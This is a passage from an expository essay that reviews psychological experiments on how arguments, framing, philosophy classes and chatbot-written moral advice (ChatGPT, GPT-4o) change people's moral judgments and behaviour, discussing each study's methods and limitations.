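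GPT-4o's reasons drew attention to circumstances that might hold, but added no evidence about the person in the question. Philosophers' counterexamples often do the same, by describing a possible case in which a principle seems to fail. Such a case can refute a claim that something is always true, but it is a much weaker objection to a claim that something is usually true. A reader can easily confuse the two kinds of claim.

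### The case that people are hard to fool

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Sperber and his fellow cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argue that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, so experiments on people reasoning alone give a misleading picture of it. A speaker benefits from persuading others, so people readily find reasons for what they already think and seldom examine those reasons closely. They examine other people's arguments more strictly, because a listener benefits from learning without being misled. If listeners had been easy to fool, they would have done better to stop listening, and communication would not have lasted.

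Some of the best evidence comes from a puzzle that most people get wrong when they work alone. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Which must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is E and 7, because only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9 per cent of students solved a puzzle of this kind alone, compared with about 75 per cent of groups of five or six. If students were grouped at random, only about 40 per cent of groups that size would include anyone who could solve it alone, so the groups did more than copy their best member.

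In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems and justify their answers. The researchers then showed each participant other people's justifications, but secretly included one of the participant's own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong.

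Mercier goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people compare what they hear with what they already believe, look for good reasons and keep track of who deserves trust. On his view, propaganda and advertising mostly fail unless they tell people what they are already inclined to accept, and people more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad. Even when people say they believe something outrageous, they seldom act on it. His example is the rumour that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. One believer turned up with a gun, but hardly any of the others did more than leave a bad review.

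The theory is consistent with several of the errors described above. If people have no reason to check arguments for things they already believe, we would expect belief bias. The students in Petty and Cacioppo's experiments relied on cues mainly when the outcome didn't affect them. Neuroscience makes people feel they understand better, but it does less to convince them.

The theory is less reassuring about philosophy. Someone who solves the card puzzle can prove her answer to the others by showing why the 7 matters. A group discussing whether a copy of a person is the same person has no such proof, so it may settle on the view of whoever argues best. Mercier also accepts that people are less careful about beliefs that have few practical consequences, and many philosophical beliefs have almost none. People are likely to be more careful when someone is trying to persuade them to hand over their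 savings.

Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary argument concerns people listening to other people's arguments. Those speakers could think of only a few arguments at a time, and listeners could stop trusting anyone who misled them. The evolutionary argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a listener could cope with the most persuasive of 1,000 arguments written by a machine. Repeating a premise may also mislead even a vigilant listener, because she doesn't notice that familiarity has affected her judgement.

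### Whether ability or training helps

Intelligence protects people against some of these errors. According to *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, people who reason better and reflect more are better at rejecting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In *ABSTRACT THOUGHT LEADS TO UNPARALLELED BEAUTY*, Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer (2024) found that, among 213 adults, those with larger vocabularies were less impressed by empty sentences. But Jonas De keersmaecker and colleagues (2020) found that repetition affected people about equally, whatever their cognitive ability. In a 2013 review, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded that intelligent people are almost as likely as others to favour arguments for their own side.

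Specialist knowledge has mixed effects as well. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) asked 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience, to rate explanations like those in the original study. Irrelevant neuroscience impressed people less as their expertise increased, and experts rated explanations lower when they contained it. Yet the study found no clear sign that experts were better than others at telling real explanations from restatements of the finding being explained, and some people with years in academia rated the restatements highly. Training in philosophy doesn't guarantee sound judgment either, since philosophers' verdicts on moral cases can depend on the order in which they read the cases.

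People do not always use what they know when they judge a claim. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made people more inclined to believe that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, even when they knew that the skirt is called a kilt. When Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether each statement was true the first time they saw it, repetition no longer made false statements more believable. But this worked only if people already knew the facts, so it is of little help with most philosophical premises.

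## Experiments that tried to change philosophical views

People can misjudge an argument without changing their minds, so researchers have also tested whether reading an argument, considering a case or taking a class changes people's moral and philosophical views. Depending on the study, they look for changes in people's answers, theories or conduct. An *answer* is a verdict on one question, such as whether a particular killing was wrong. A *theory* is a general principle or belief that bears on many questions, such as the principle that one should always save the most lives.

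A student who reads about factory farming might say that eating chicken is wrong, decide that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, or stop buying chicken. Any of these can happen without the others. She may say eating chicken is wrong because she thinks her teacher wants that answer, accept the principle but keep eating chicken, or give up chicken because her friends have.

### Order and wording

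In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral scenarios in different orders, and the order changed all three groups' judgements by similar amounts. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

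The scenarios were versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. Drop is like Push, except that pulling a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path. Participants read Switch and one of the other two in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

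Switch received an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good) when people read it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average rating for Push hardly differed, at 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes a similar asymmetry, in which order affects judgments only of actions that people normally accept, and only when they have just considered one that they reject.

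Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. Participants rated Push and Switch the same 24 per cent of the time when Switch came first and 45 per cent of the time when it came second. Since the order was assigned at random, at least about a fifth of participants must have given a verdict that depended on it.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 800 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die, and there was a similar pair of scenarios about a nuclear accident. The percentages who chose the gamble in the first scenario they read were:

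| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32 | 79 |
| Other academics | 43 | 83 |

By the same reasoning, nearly half of the philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other description. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that such choices may be rational, because people may read "200 will be saved" as *at least* 200, and "600 will die" as at least 600. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Each wording meant the same in both scenarios, yet in the second scenario people's answers shifted towards those given under the opposite wording. Experts on framing should also have known that the numbers were exact.

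Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on the first trolley case as the other participants (a median of 98 seconds instead of 49), but order and wording affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or a stable opinion beforehand, were no less affected. Specialists in ethics rated the two trolley cases equally 26 per cent of the time when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. The shift was smaller among other philosophers (42 to 52 per cent), though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

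*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later work has confirmed these findings. The findings are good evidence that training does not stabilize quick verdicts on familiar cases. But 98 seconds is a short time to think about a moral problem, and no participant heard a colleague's objections.

### Arguments about a taboo

Order and wording are not reasons to change a view, so a shift in response to them is usually a bad sign. Ideally, people would be persuaded by good arguments but not by bad ones. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) seemed to find this in an experiment with 142 participants, who read a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex using contraception. Most people condemn what the siblings do, although the story says that nobody is harmed.

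Some participants read a strong argument that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, so disgust is no reason to condemn two siblings who avoided that danger by using contraception. Others read a weak argument that the siblings were adding to the amount of love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when participants had two minutes to think before answering.

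*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two attempts to replicate this with Czech students. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made any difference. Among 717, the strong argument worked slightly better, and extra time didn't change its advantage. Both samples were more than twice the size of the original, so the original result was probably a fluke or depended on the participants or the setting.

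Paxton and his co-authors also found that people became more willing to sacrifice one person to save several after answering trick arithmetic questions, which are easy to get wrong without careful thought. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two failed attempts to replicate work from their paper, at least one of which repeated this experiment. By contrast, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that in a more recent study, thinking of reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences.

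Participants who held on to their view of the siblings may have taken the argument into account. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that many readers don't believe that what the siblings did was harmless. Someone who expects the siblings to regret it, or their family to suffer, can accept the argument about birth defects and still think they acted wrongly.

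### Defending the opposite answer

People can also adopt a new answer without hearing any argument. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people in Sweden a questionnaire on a clipboard, with 12 moral statements to rate from 1 to 9. The statements were general principles for some participants and current controversies for others, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a slip carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing versions with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that governments should forbid surveillance now appeared to have agreed that they should permit it.

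The experimenter then asked participants to read out some of the statements, including the altered ones, and explain their ratings. Sixty-nine per cent of the participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their original position at least once. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was extreme.

This result is a reason to be cautious about using people's explanations as evidence of how they came to a view. Half the participants gave reasons for an answer that the experimenters had written for them, and would presumably have denied that anyone had influenced them. This doesn't prove that they had no real moral views. Some may have assumed they had misread the statement the first time, and others may have seen merit on both sides.

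Strandberg and colleagues used a similar trick in a 2018 study of political attitudes. They found that people's views moved towards the false answers and were still shifted a week later. The shift was larger when people had explained the false answer in their own words.

### When a case changes a principle

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) examined whether one counterexample changes the moral principles of people who aren't philosophers. It used the Transplant case, in which a doctor could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, yet most people also agree strongly with the principle that, when lives are at stake, one should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible.

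In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories, and Transplant was the last story for half of them. They then rated their agreement with the principle on an unmarked slider scored from 0 to 100. About six hours later, 67 of them returned, judged unrelated stories and rated the principle again. Among those who returned, the people who had read Transplant agreed with the principle less than the others, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 later, although nobody had given them an argument or pointed out a contradiction.

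Of the 373 people who began the second experiment, 117 provided usable data from both sessions. Straight after the stories, there was an 82 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person who had not read Transplant rated the principle higher than one who had, compared with 50 per cent if the case had no effect. After the delay, the figure was 80 per cent. It was 67 per cent among people asked about the principle only after the delay, so the effect didn't depend on having committed to an answer earlier in the day.

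About two thirds of participants dropped out of each experiment. Horne and colleagues found no reliable difference between the first ratings of those who left and those who stayed, but the final groups were small. Six hours is also a short time for testing whether a change in someone's moral principles lasts.

It is less clear whether people changed their theory or only their reading of a sentence. Someone might agree with "whatever means necessary" while thinking of breaking speed limits and commandeering boats, then lower her rating when she reads Transplant and realises that the phrase also covers killing patients. Her views about when to kill would not have changed. Horne and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think people probably had acts like killing in mind from the start, given the reference to life and death. Asking participants about a new case that the principle also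 covers would help settle this, because people who changed their theory should answer that case differently too.

If the change was real, it may also have been reasonable, because Transplant is a counterexample to the principle for anyone who thinks the doctor must not kill. A change that depends on the order of the cases is harder to defend. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies, philosophers read both trolley cases before answering questions about principles, so the order gave them no extra information. One of these principles was the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which in their version holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. By this principle, Push is worse than Switch.

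In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read Switch first, and 46 per cent if they had read Push first. They seemed to have adjusted a theory to fit answers that depended partly on the order of the cases. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, drew attention to this result. But the effect did not appear in 2015, when the figures were 59 per cent with Switch first and 62 per cent with Switch second. The later questionnaire differed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took it under conditions close to the original ones without knowing of the earlier research, which is too few for a proper comparison.

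The 2015 study did find that philosophers' principles depended on which case they had read. Of those who read Drop, 32 per cent said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them in a less personal way, compared with 22 per cent of those who read Push, which involves physical contact. Most of these philosophers already knew the trolley problem, so reading Push should have given them little new reason to think worse of personal harm. The evidence is therefore strong that order changes philosophers' answers, but mixed on whether it changes their theories.

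### Belief in free will

Researchers have tested belief in free will far more often than any other philosophical belief. In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had people read either a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will or a passage from the same book that didn't mention it. Those who read the argument believed in free will less and were more willing to cheat on a test. Many researchers then looked for other effects, and several failed to replicate the original ones.

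Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, combined 145 of these experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, messages against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who received such a message believed in free will less than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect depended on the method:

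| Method | Change in belief in free will (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Reading a text | −0.18 |
| Reading and pondering a series of statements | −0.29 |
| Watching a video | −0.41 |
| Reading a text and statements | −0.79 |

The last two figures overstate the effects of the videos and the combined method, because those experiments always used a comparison group that had received messages *in favour of* free will. Across all methods, the effect was 0.42 standard deviations compared with such groups and 0.18 compared with neutral ones. Published studies also reported effects about twice as large as unpublished ones (0.51 and 0.23).

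A persuasive passage on a deep question moves the average reader a little, and the effect may not last. The effect was 0.38 when researchers measured belief before any other task and 0.21 when they measured it after another task, although the two sets of studies also differed in other ways. The effect was larger, at 0.46, when researchers asked people to summarise the message before stating their beliefs. Those people may have understood the message better, or guessed what the experimenter hoped to hear.

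The changes extended beyond the exact claim people had read about. Belief in determinism rose by 0.17 standard deviations, and belief that the mind is separate from the body fell. Since several connected beliefs changed together, this is some evidence that people's theories changed, but all of it comes from questionnaires.

Genschow and colleagues found no good evidence that these attempts to lower belief in free will affected conduct or related judgements, including cheating, antisocial behaviour and how severely people would punish wrongdoers. The effects reported earlier came mostly from studies with too few participants. Hardly anyone in these experiments gave up believing in free will, so the results don't show that doing so would leave behaviour unchanged. If lowering belief by a full standard deviation increased cheating by 0.2 standard deviations, lowering it by 0.29 would increase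 cheating by about 0.06. A researcher would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that.

It is also unclear what a person who doubts free will should do differently. Many people think someone can be responsible for her actions even if earlier events determined them. They could accept all of Crick's neuroscience and still see no excuse to cheat.

### Choosing from behind a veil

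An exercise designed to make people impartial has had more effect on their choices. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society's rules by asking what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in that society. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with over 6,000 participants, that adapted this idea. Participants first considered a dilemma as though they didn't know which of the people affected they would be, then judged it in its ordinary form.

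In a case like Push, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people would have a five in six chance of surviving if the hiker dies and a one in six chance otherwise, so self-interest favours pushing from behind the veil. Huang and colleagues found that people who had gone through the exercise were more likely to favour the greater good in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a policy question about self-driving cars. They were also more likely to choose the more effective of two charities for a real donation. Further tests ruled out some simpler explanations, including that people were repeating their first answer or had practised thinking about probabilities.

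The same group later applied the exercise to the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) had participants imagine that they didn't know whether they were young or old, then asked them who should get scarce ventilators. The exercise shifted preferences towards saving younger patients, and older participants went from opposing that policy to supporting it. The first study had 414 participants, and a replication with 1,276 gave the same result.

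Whether these participants improved their views depends on a philosophical dispute. Rawls's veil hid the odds of ending up in each position, and he thought people behind it would protect whoever was worst off. The economist John Harsanyi gave them equal odds and concluded that they would maximise average welfare. The experiments used something close to Harsanyi's version, so the exercise favoured the answer it produced. A participant could also accept that she would gamble on being one of the five and still deny that this gives anyone the right to kill the hiker.

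The donation is better evidence of changed behavior than an answer about a boxcar, but it was a single choice made during the experiment. Other researchers had similar success with an ordinary argument. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman held a contest to find the philosophical argument that best persuaded people to give to charity, and tested entries on participants who had a chance to win $10 and could promise some of it to charity. The winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, raised the average promise from about $2.60 to about $4. The judges chose it for its effect on donations, so its win is little evidence that it was the soundest entry.

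### Classes that change what students buy

Experiments that last a few minutes may underestimate how much arguments can change people's views. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) followed 137 Princeton students through a semester of moral philosophy and compared them with 62 students who weren't taking the course. At the beginning and end of term, the students rated the morality of actions such as eating meat, having an abortion and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. The class discussed arguments on both sides of these questions.

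Oktar and colleagues measured how far each rating moved in either direction, because the course did not aim at particular conclusions. Across the 12 issues the course covered, the philosophy students' ratings moved about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale than the other students' did, and the philosophy students were more likely to switch sides. They also reported relying more on deliberation and less on intuition. Students who reported a larger drop in reliance on intuition tended to change their views more, while those who reported more deliberation mainly became more confident.

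The students chose their own courses, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, although they started with similar views. Philosophy students also learn that a good answer is supposed to rest on reasons, and may describe their thinking accordingly. Since the ratings moved in both directions, the results cannot show whether the students' views improved.

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) used campus restaurant receipts to study students' conduct, because receipts are better evidence than students' own reports. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article, could watch a related video and attended a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms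 is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity.

The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52 per cent of each group's purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent for those who had studied charity. In percentage points, the change in purchases was about half the size of the difference in opinion. Students may have compensated by eating more meat off campus, which the receipts could not show.

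A second study by the same three researchers, published in 2023, had similar results. They taught 730 students about the ethics of eating meat, and half the students also saw a film with footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no difference between those who had seen the film and those who hadn't. Among 113 students with receipts, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases, while its share stayed the same among 226 students who had not had the lesson. The drop may have been greater among those who saw the film, but the sample was too small to be sure. Unlike in the first study, the researchers did not assign students to the comparison group, so this study is weaker evidence that the lesson caused the change.

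Neither study shows how much of the effect came from the philosophical argument. Students also discussed meat with classmates and a teaching assistant for almost an hour, and may have changed their purchases to fit what those people seemed to approve of, rather than because the argument persuaded them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some classes an equally friendly discussion based on an argument with a known flaw, and see whether meat purchases fell by as much.

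One possible reason the lessons changed conduct and the messages about free will did not is that the lessons' conclusion was about something the students did every day, so anyone convinced by the article knew how to act on it at lunch. The lessons also took much longer than reading a passage from Crick.

The best evidence that such a change can last comes from a less philosophical lesson. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante randomly assigned college students to hear a 50-minute talk about how eating meat affects the climate and health. In 2023 they reported that the talk lowered the share of meals with meat among those students' purchases by 5.6 percentage points over the following three years, with no sign of the effect fading. The talk relied mainly on factual claims that listeners could look up, so this result does not show that the effect of a moral argument alone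 would have lasted as long.

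## Moral arguments written by language models

People wrote the arguments in most of those experiments, but a language model can write a moral argument for either side of a question in seconds. Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers were testing whether its moral advice changes people's minds. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They recruited 1,851 people in the United States, showed each of them one of these answers and asked them to judge the trolley problem. Some participants knew that ChatGPT had written the answer, and the rest thought it came from "a moral advisor".

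In the version where saving five people means pushing a stranger off a bridge, 63 per cent of people approved of pushing if ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25 per cent if it had argued against it. When the same advice came from the supposed moral advisor, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent.

The analysis covered only the 767 people who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. Those who had skimmed the advice were probably less influenced by it. If it had no effect on the excluded 59 per cent, the 38-point gap for ChatGPT would shrink to about 16 points across the whole sample.

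Eighty per cent of participants said they would have given the same verdict without the advice, but many participants must have been mistaken about themselves. They were randomly assigned their advice, so both groups should have given similar answers about what they would have decided without it. Instead, people who had read advice to push were much more likely to say they would have approved of pushing anyway. The 80 per cent figure alone doesn't reveal this error, because a 38-point gap between the groups could arise if each kind of advice changed the minds of only 19 per cent of its readers.

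### Advice with the reasons removed

ChatGPT's answers contained both a verdict and reasons for it, and readers could have been following either. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge experiment with 1,269 people. For some of them, the researchers deleted the reasons and left only the sentence that said what to do. The percentages who thought it right to push were:

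| | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77 | 23 |
| "Moral advisor", with reasons | 75 | 18 |
| "Moral advisor", without reasons | 78 | 19 |

ChatGPT's advice worked just as well without reasons. It made a difference of 43 percentage points with reasons and 54 without, though the 11-point gap could be due to chance. Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with reasons, rating it 3.95 instead of 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6, but they were no more likely to follow it.

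Krügel and colleagues suggest that people dislike deciding moral dilemmas, so they take any advice as a way out and then tell themselves it was plausible. The published version, *Justification optional*, makes this suggestion more cautiously. A simpler explanation is that readers learned nothing new from the reasons. Anyone who reads the bridge case can see that pushing would save more lives but would kill someone, so a paragraph repeating one of these points may add little.

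Landes and colleagues tested more ordinary situations in three experiments in the UK. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for keeping the promise and four for breaking it. The selfish advice was that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand.

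In the first experiment, 189 people read six such dilemmas with advice that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or Frederick Shields, who "holds a PhD in philosophy". They answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one. Selfish advice lowered their answers by about 13 points relative to unselfish advice. The supposed source of the advice made no clear difference to their answers, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT.

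Readers outside an experiment may not know who wrote an argument. *A moral Turing test* (Google DeepMind, 2026) showed people justifications for moral and non-moral choices and asked whether a person or a language model had written each one. Participants did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time.

In the second experiment, 490 people answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI two questions of their own. It gave half of them sensible advice and the other half nonsense. For example, it told one participant, who had asked what to do about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, that daily sessions of interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant would help. Participants rated the good version 38 and the bad one −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. They then read advice on their original dilemma,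 which was presented as AdviceAI's but used the text from the first experiment, and answered the dilemma again.

AdviceAI's record made no reliable difference to how much its advice swayed participants. The gap between participants given selfish advice and those given unselfish advice grew by about 24 points if AdviceAI had performed well and 29 if it had performed badly. This counts against the idea that people judge the source first and trust its advice accordingly, though participants might still have deferred to any advice that looked reasonable.

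The third experiment tested this on 663 people, who all received selfish advice from a chatbot that had performed well. One group saw the usual reasons. A second saw a recommendation without reasons, followed by a restatement of the dilemma to make up the length. A third saw absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

People who saw no reasons moved 7 points towards the selfish option. The reported averages imply that those who saw the usual reasons moved about 10. Landes and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two groups and concluded that people accepted the recommendation because it seemed good enough. But the groups were too small to rule out that the reasons added as much as 7 points, which would double the shift seen without them.

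The comparison also made it hard for the reasons to matter. The version without reasons still mentioned both prices, so readers could already see the main attraction of breaking the promise. The "good" reasons were good only in comparison with the absurd ones. In the first experiment, people rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and the unselfish advice at 79. The result is therefore little evidence of what an excellent argument would do.

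Absurd reasons moved people 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and advise caution about it. No group answered twice without receiving advice, so some of the movement may have come from thinking about the laptop again. Even so, people who saw absurd reasons ended up about 14 points less selfish, relative to their first answers, than people who saw none, so they must have read enough of the advice to notice that something was wrong with it.

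### Arguing against an answer someone has already given

A chatbot that disagrees with a person's stated view might meet more resistance than one that gives advice before the person has decided. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Japan with 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. Participants judged the bridge and switch cases and rated how confident they were and how difficult they found the decision. An experimenter then reminded them of each answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against it from five perspectives. Participants read the argument aloud and judged the case again.

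About a third of them changed sides:

| Percentage who reversed their judgement | Switch | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 23 | 32 |
| Older adults | 39 | 41 |

The age difference in reversals could be due to chance, although older people's ratings moved significantly further in the switch case. Age was also hard to separate from familiarity with language models, since 47 of the 56 younger people had used one before, compared with only 9 of the 74 older people. Older people with lower scores on a test of cognitive ability were more likely to reverse their judgement in the bridge case, but not in the switch case.

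In the switch case, people who were more confident in their decision were less likely to reverse it. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of a reversal by 0.57, so someone with a 40 per cent chance of reversing at a confidence of 2 would have about an 18 per cent chance at 4. The effect was weaker in the bridge case and could be due to chance there. In both cases, people who found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it. Neither trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted reversals. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found that ChatGPT's influence was unrelated to trust in AI, and that people with a stronger fear of being wrong followed advice more, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert.

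Some of the reversals may have been unrelated to the argument. Someone who is unsure whether an act is "somewhat appropriate" or "somewhat inappropriate" might switch between the two if asked twice on the same day, so low confidence would predict these switches too. Tamura and colleagues had no group that judged the cases again without a counterargument, and none that learned only that ChatGPT disagreed. They also note that they cannot tell whether a person's counterargument would have worked equally well. In a dissertation, Wolff found that opposing advice from people and from AI had about the same effect on earlier decisions.

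### Estimating two moral inclinations separately

In a trolley problem, someone who refuses to push a stranger to his death to save several others may care a great deal about rules against killing, or care little about saving more lives, so the answer alone doesn't show the principle behind it. Philosophers call moral thinking based on rules and duties *deontological*, and thinking based on everyone's overall welfare *utilitarian*. In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) measured the two inclinations separately using process dissociation, a method borrowed from memory research.

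The method requires two versions of each dilemma. In the *incongruent* version, causing harm prevents a greater harm, so the two principles conflict. In the *congruent* version, the harm achieves too little to justify it, so refusing is right under both principles. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* gives the example of a baby who is about to cry and reveal townspeople hiding from soldiers. Smothering the baby would save the townspeople from being murdered in the incongruent version, but only from hard labour in the congruent version.

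The model supposes that a person judges by consequences with probability *U*. Otherwise, she refuses to cause harm on principle with probability *D*, and accepts the harm if neither inclination decides the matter. She therefore refuses congruent harms with probability *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* and incongruent harms with probability (1 − *U*)*D*. Rearranging gives:

*U* = share of congruent harms refused − share of incongruent harms refused

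*D* = share of incongruent harms refused ÷ (1 − *U*)

Suppose a woman answers ten dilemmas of each kind, then answers them again after talking to a chatbot. The table shows how her scores might change after conversations with two chatbots.

| | Congruent harms refused | Incongruent harms refused | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| After a chatbot that argues from consequences | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
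| After a chatbot that argues from rules | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

In the second row, she refuses half as many incongruent harms as before, and according to the scores, this is entirely due to a stronger concern for consequences. If her congruent refusals had instead fallen from 8 to 5, *U* would have stayed at 0.20 and *D* would have fallen to about 0.38. She would then seem to have become less reluctant to cause harm, whether or not it did any good. Researchers who used only incongruent dilemmas could not distinguish these two changes.

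A high deontological score may reflect a preference for not acting rather than belief in a rule, because refusing always means leaving things as they are. A later method, the CNI model, separates this preference from concern for rules. But it requires more data, and a commenter at Minds Online, a web conference, says the usual set of dilemmas is too small for the model to score individuals.

### Two weeks after talking to a chatbot

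Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used process dissociation to test whether conversations with a chatbot change these inclinations and whether the change lasts. They set up two versions of GPT-4o, one to argue from moral rules and the other from consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with one of the chatbots and then judged it again. These discussions averaged about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas once more on their own.

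Each chatbot strengthened people's inclination toward the kind of moral reasoning it used. Immediately after the discussions, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination than the other group, and the group with the consequence-based chatbot scored 0.98 higher on utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. By then, people with the rule-based chatbot had kept about 72 per cent of their gain over their own starting scores, and people with the consequence-based chatbot had kept about 81 per cent.

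These effects are large for at most a few hours of conversation, and well above the average effect of messages against free will. Lyu and colleagues say their results suggest "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". They reason that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have returned to their old views after they stopped talking to it.

But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed with the chatbot. A participant who remembered deciding that it was right to smother the baby could give that answer again without having adopted any general principle. After two weeks, participants could have forgotten some of their verdicts and remembered others, which would produce the kind of decline that Lyu and colleagues observed. People also like to be consistent, and the false answers in Strandberg's experiment still affected people's views a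 week later.

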